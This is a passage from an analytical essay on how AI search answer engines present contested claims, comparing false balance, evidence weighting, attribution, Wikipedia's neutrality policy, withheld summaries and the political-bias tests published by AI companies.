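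Giving two sides equal weight works badly when one has much better evidence, a problem called false balance. Beers mentions industry-funded campaigns to contest the link between smoking and cancer. An engine that gave those campaigns half of its answer would have led readers to think that scientists were evenly split.

Someone also has to decide what the sides are. The rent-control answer in the table has two, landlords and existing tenants, but people who hope to move to the city may have different interests from both. They have no association and published none of the five pages, so an answer that divides its space equally between the organised groups leaves them out.

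The obvious remedy, choosing documents by stance, removed more than half of the tilt in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. But if someone asked whether smoking causes cancer, an engine using this method would look for pages that deny it.

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) propose a safer version but haven't tested it. Companies would set diversity quotas for reliable sources only. This would keep out the worst pages, but someone would first have to decide which sources are reliable.

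### Weight by evidence

Weighting views by evidence avoids false balance. It also gives the most useful of the rent-control answers, because a city council can act on the finding about exemptions but not on two opposing slogans.

It can be hard to settle who decides what the evidence shows, because experts can disagree and the official position may depend on where the reader lives. In their audit of Google and Baidu, Zha and Chang put abortion, gender-affirming care and HIV in a separate category of health topics because laws or clinical guidelines on them differ between jurisdictions. An engine that follows official guidelines on these topics first has to choose which country's guidelines to use.

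Evidence also can't settle questions of value. A review can estimate how many homes would go unbuilt under a rent-control law, but not how many unbuilt homes would be an acceptable trade-off for letting one family stay. If an engine cites the review and concludes that the city shouldn't adopt rent control, it has added a value judgement that the review doesn't contain.

On such questions, an engine could instead weight views by how common they are, as Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues at Amazon (2026) argue in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*. They object that developers build RAG systems as if every question had one correct answer. Reading more documents should narrow down the answer to a question of fact, but on a question of opinion it should give a more accurate picture of how views vary. Of 36 data sets for testing RAG systems,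 they found only one that tests how well a system summarises opinions.

In their own system, a language model first splits each document by subject and labels the opinions in each part, including their strength and whether they are positive or negative. The search software then uses these labels along with the text.

To test it, the researchers measured how far the opinions in the retrieved documents were from those in the whole collection. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in score that would turn one spread of scores into the other. Suppose a positive review scores +20 and a negative one −20. If 60% of all reviews are positive, but 90% of the retrieved ones are, then 30% of the retrieved reviews would have to move 40 points, and the distance is 0.3 × 40 = 12. If 80% of the retrieved reviews were positive, the distance would fall to 0.2 × 40 = 8.

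Labelling the opinions reduced this distance by 18% on a forum for online sellers and by 24% to 48% for reviews of three hotels. In blind comparisons of answers to the forum questions, people preferred the new system's answers 38 times out of 48.

These results are promising but limited. The five people who compared the answers were colleagues of the researchers. The researchers also picked subjects on which opinions were mixed, where the method could help most. The labels may not be the main reason for the improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 prepared the documents, splitting them by subject without labelling the opinions gave a wider spread of views than the full system.

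Agrawal and colleagues also set out what an ideal system would minimise, which can be simplified as:

total error = retrieval gap + α × reader gap + β × largest group gap

Each gap is a distance from the real spread of opinion. The retrieval gap concerns the documents the system finds, and the reader gap concerns what people think the spread is after reading the answer. The largest group gap prevents a system from doing well overall while misrepresenting one group, such as small sellers. The designer chooses the weights α and β. The experiments measured the retrieval gap but not the reader gap, which matters more for laundering because a system could retrieve the real spread of opinion on rent control and still state the landlords' opinion as fact.

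The method estimates what people think from the documents in the collection, which would cause another problem on the open web. Most guests probably write one review each on a hotel website, but a landlords' association can publish 50 web pages about rent control while most tenants publish nothing. Weighting by prevalence would then give the most weight to whoever publishes most.

### Attribute every contested judgement

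An engine that attributes each claim to its speaker can report a dispute without settling it, and readers can take that speaker's interests into account. This works for questions of value as well as fact. *Understanding political bias and information transparency in the age of AI* describes research with a similar aim, in which political neutrality means being accurate and open about sources. The researchers prefer this to measuring a model's answers against a supposed neutral centre.

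One objection to attributing claims is that it makes answers longer, but one attribution can cover several sentences, and many claims don't need any. "Rent control would choke off the supply of new homes" has ten words, and naming the association adds five. Six such attributions would take up more than a third of an 83-word answer, the average length of an AI Overview in one large sample.

Readers may also skip the names or not recognise them, and some names can mislead, such as the American College of Pediatricians. The engine could add a description, but descriptions can contain judgements too. Beers calls the organisation a purveyor of disinformation, and its members would presumably call it a medical association. A description that both could accept would state something checkable, such as that the organisation opposes gender transition for children.

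Attribution also doesn't correct an answer's emphasis. An answer could name every speaker, and so avoid laundering, but still inherit its sources' framing if it opened with housing supply, gave three sentences to landlords and mentioned tenants at the end.

An engine could preserve attributions by recording who made each claim before it starts writing. In Kwon's experiments, models kept a claim's source and uncertainty more often when these appeared on separate labelled lines. An engine could format its source pages this way, with one line for the claim and another for the person who made it. Nobody has tested this on a live engine. It would also need software that identifies speakers reliably, which simple word lists can't do.

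Other proposals would change what readers see around the text:

- Aral and colleagues want each significant claim to link to the exact passage that supports it. They also want badges on claims that reputable sources dispute.
- The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) suggests that Google could show how many sources lie behind each citation icon and rank the cited sources by authority.

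A link to the exact passage would have taken readers of Copilot's answer about NATO straight to the politician's remark, but only if they clicked. A source count beside the icon would be visible without a click, but it could make a claim look well supported when five websites had printed the same press release.

A badge is also visible at once. Aral and colleagues cite research in which similar signals made people less likely to rely too much on AI, without slowing them down. That research concerned wrong answers, so badges might work differently for value judgements. Calling evidence "contested" is also a judgement. Google effectively made that judgement in its summary on detransition when it reported "no definitive consensus" based on one campaigning group's claim.

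### Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's neutrality policy combines attribution with weighting, and volunteers have used it on millions of articles. An editor who wanted to use the newspaper's sentence about rent control would go through roughly these steps:

1. Check whether reliable sources seriously dispute the claim. If they don't, the editor states it as plain fact, with a reference but without "argues". "Smoking is harmful" would pass.
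2. If they do, name whoever holds the view. "Many people think" isn't good enough without a survey to support it.
3. Give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. Its popularity with the public or with Wikipedia's editors doesn't count, and the view of a tiny minority may get no space at all.
4. Choose words that don't take sides. "Choke off" would become "reduce", unless the editor quoted the association. Even "claims" is suspect, because it hints that the speaker may be wrong.

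An answer engine that followed these steps might write:

> A review of research found that tenants in controlled flats stay longer and that some owners sell their properties. The effect on construction depends largely on whether the law exempts new homes. The landlords' association argues that rent control would reduce the supply of new homes, while the tenants' union argues that it would help families stay in the district.

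This is shorter than the average AI Overview in that sample, which weakens the objection about length. The answer names the speakers, includes the condition that the original answer dropped, and doesn't present the review as settling what the city should do. Someone could still dispute the choice to open with the review, or to use a single review to represent the research.

The policy is harder to copy than the four steps suggest, because it leaves open which sources are reliable and when a dispute is serious. Wikipedia's editors settle such questions by arguing about them, sometimes for years. Articles with few editors, or with editors who think alike, are more likely to reflect those editors' views. An answer engine writes in seconds, and no editor with a different view can object. A second model could check each draft against the rules, but it might well miss the same problems as the first.

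The rule also carries over any bias in the sources that editors consider reliable. The news outlets that English Wikipedia cites lean moderately liberal, so giving views space in proportion to their prominence in those outlets would reproduce that lean.

### Declining to summarise

An engine can avoid presenting a source's judgement as its own by not writing an answer. Readers then see who published each page, and Agarwal and Sen's experiment showed that they click on more pages. Leaving out the answer makes most sense for breaking news. For example, Google would have done better to omit the overview that named the winner of a boxing match before it had taken place.

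If an engine withholds its summary, the reader is left with the ranking of results, which can also favour one framing. For example, the first few results on rent control might all treat supply as the main issue. The company running the engine also has to choose which subjects get no summary, and it could apply that choice unevenly.

Google states that it aims to keep AI Overviews off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics", and that they may not appear for current events. Measurements of how often they do appear seem to contradict each other:

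| Study | Searches | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | trending, all subjects | 13.7% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | trending, politics | 7.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, March–April 2026 | trending, health | 26.6% |
| Grossman and colleagues, December 2025 | trending, all subjects | 8.1% |
| Grossman and colleagues, December 2025 | a representative sample of real searches | 51.5% |
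| Grossman and colleagues, December 2025 | what a named US politician is known for | 93.8% |

Grossman and colleagues also report that overviews appeared often for debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights. But Xu and colleagues conclude that Google suppresses overviews on politically sensitive topics.

The main reason for the difference is the kind of search. Both teams found that overviews were rare for trending searches, so neither the date nor the method explains much of the difference. Just over half of the searches Xu and colleagues used were about sport, and fewer than 8% were phrased as questions. People searching for something in the news often type only a name or a fixture, while those who want to understand a controversy are more likely to ask a question. Even among trending searches, overviews appeared for 84.3% of questions beginning with "how" and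 73.4% of those beginning with "why".

Google also seems to hold back more on new events than on long-running arguments. In the December data, 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the past five days produced an overview, compared with 12.7% of those that had been trending for longer. Google may still be more cautious about politics in particular, since the rate for trending political searches was about half the overall rate. But that comparison doesn't account for phrasing, and political searches may include more bare names and breaking stories.

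The share of searches that produce an AI overview can depend almost entirely on which searches are tested, so no single percentage can describe how often overviews appear on contested topics. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) found that Google produced an overview for 97.0% of 499 English queries, and for at least 90% in every subject category.

The policy can also change without an announcement. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. They connect the rise to a change in US politics, citing the order against "federal censorship" that President Trump signed on the first day of his second term. Two sets of results can't establish that cause, and Google was expanding overviews on most subjects at the time. Still, in the countries that already had overviews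 in 2024, the rate for health queries in general rose by only 42%, so Google had probably lifted a specific restriction on Covid. Only half of the AI answers to Covid queries showed any references, compared with 92% of other AI answers.

Readers rarely learn why an answer is missing. The ADM+S Centre describes a study of more than 17,000 Google results in Australia between April and June 2025, which found AI Overviews on nearly half of political and news searches. On others, Google displayed the message "An AI Overview is not available for this search", most often for political figures and sensitive political topics. Readers couldn't tell from the message whether Google lacked good sources, had a technical problem or had decided not to answer. An engine could give its reason in one line, such as "we don't summarise news about candidates during an election".

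If one product withholds an answer, users may also just ask another. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, reports a quick test in which Google's default search still left AI content out of results about elections, while AI Mode and Gemini answered.

### Excluding a source or balancing it

The standards conflict most sharply over sources that one side considers discredited. Beers uses the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term "boundary work" for drawing a line between science and non-science. In Beers's view, the developers of an answer engine do this whenever they decide which sources to trust, and the sentence about "no definitive consensus" on detransition shows that Google did it badly. Beers writes that people committed to transgender people's well-being would prefer summaries not to cite groups that endorse conversion therapy, but doesn't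 demand an outright ban.

To answer whether detransition is rare, a system built for viewpoint balance would instead look for pages on both sides, and SEGM's blog post would be an obvious choice for the side that doubts that it is. Beers wants the engine to give scientific authority to the sources that have earned it. Agrawal and colleagues warn against hidden filtering because users can't check what a company has excluded, which in their words makes bias "invisible rather than absent".

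Beers's definition of disinformation covers groups whose scientific and medical peers have rejected their views, and whose values oppose transgender people's self-determination and access to care. People with different values could often agree on whether a group meets the first criterion, but not the second, because their disagreement is partly about whether parents or therapists should have a say in a child's transition. An engine that excluded sources for their values would take a side in that disagreement before it began writing its answer.

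The first test has a drawback too. If an engine had excluded everyone whom the experts of the time rejected, it would have excluded the transgender people who, as Beers acknowledges, corrected the medical consensus.

An engine can reduce much of the conflict by separating questions of fact from questions of value. How many people detransition is a factual question, so the engine should weight each estimate by the quality of the studies behind it. If SEGM's criticism is worth including, the engine can name the group and state its position. What a parent should do when a child questions their gender depends partly on values, so the engine can describe the main positions and who holds them. It should also report any evidence that a recommended therapy is harmful, since that is a question of fact. Google's summary did none of this when it presented a Christian organisation's advice in neutral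 words.

Wikipedia's policy takes a similar middle position. Editors can't reject a source only because it is biased, but they can reject it as unreliable or give its view very little space. They also keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have discussed. If an answer engine published a list of the sources it excluded, with reasons, groups that thought they had been wrongly excluded could challenge the decision.

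### What the companies promise and test

Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* leaves much of the work to readers, advising them to check important information in more than one place and ask for different opinions. This is sensible, but readers have little reason to ask for another opinion when the answer looks like a fact. Bernard notes that Google's statement on elections doesn't discuss bias.

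OpenAI and Anthropic have set out their aims in more detail. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour, included the headings "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum".

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. Another model scores the answers for five kinds of bias. One is presenting political opinions as the model's own instead of as other people's views, which is close to laundering. Another is covering only one side when several are legitimate, which is often how an inherited framing appears in an answer.

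The test would therefore be useful for answer engines, but OpenAI left web search out of it because search involves separate systems for finding and selecting sources. The company estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, so it isn't the rate for political questions.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic aims for Claude to use neutral terms where possible, avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, and represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The last aim combines weighting by evidence with room for different values.

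Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposite sides of a topic, such as a request for an essay supporting a policy and another for an essay opposing it. A model judges whether both responses are equally helpful and thorough. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, while the other companies' models ranged from 66% (Llama 4) to 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The description of the test doesn't mention web search.

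Newer models did about as well. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. It also reports a test that did involve web search, with more than 600 questions about the US midterm elections. Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of them and Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. But Anthropic measured only whether the models searched, not which sources they used or how balanced their answers were.

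Tests without search measure only the model's own leanings, so they provide little evidence about whether it adopts the framing of its sources. A model could score 95% for even-handedness on such a test and still write a one-sided answer from five one-sided pages.

The companies also disagree about declining to answer. In their bias tests, Anthropic counts refusals against a model, while OpenAI counts only those with no valid justification. Google treats withholding an overview as a precaution. Bernard doubts that refusing to discuss a political topic is in itself a sign of bias. Refusals could show bias if a model refused one side's questions more often, and paired requests are a good way to test for that.

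Perplexity has published less. Bernard reports that it forbids using its product for political campaigning and set up an information hub for the November 2024 elections, which was inactive by June 2026. Neither measure determines how an ordinary answer should treat a contested judgement.

Changing a model's instructions might help with tone. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two colleagues found that users overwhelmingly see some popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt made many models seem more neutral and more trustworthy. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, an instruction to be unbiased usually increased the lean in citations. Both results can be true, because Hall's team measured how answers seemed to users, and an answer can sound more neutral while still relying on the same outlets. Users' ratings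 are also unlikely to reflect laundering, because users can't tell from the answer alone that a speaker's name is missing.

Regulators have focused on AI Overviews mainly because of their effect on publishers. Xu and colleagues report that the European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority have both targeted the feature, amid concern that it takes traffic and advertising revenue from the websites it summarises. A rule that made engines credit publishers more clearly would show readers where a claim had appeared, but not necessarily who had made it. In the rent-control example, the engine already linked to the newspaper but didn't name the landlords' association that had made the claim.
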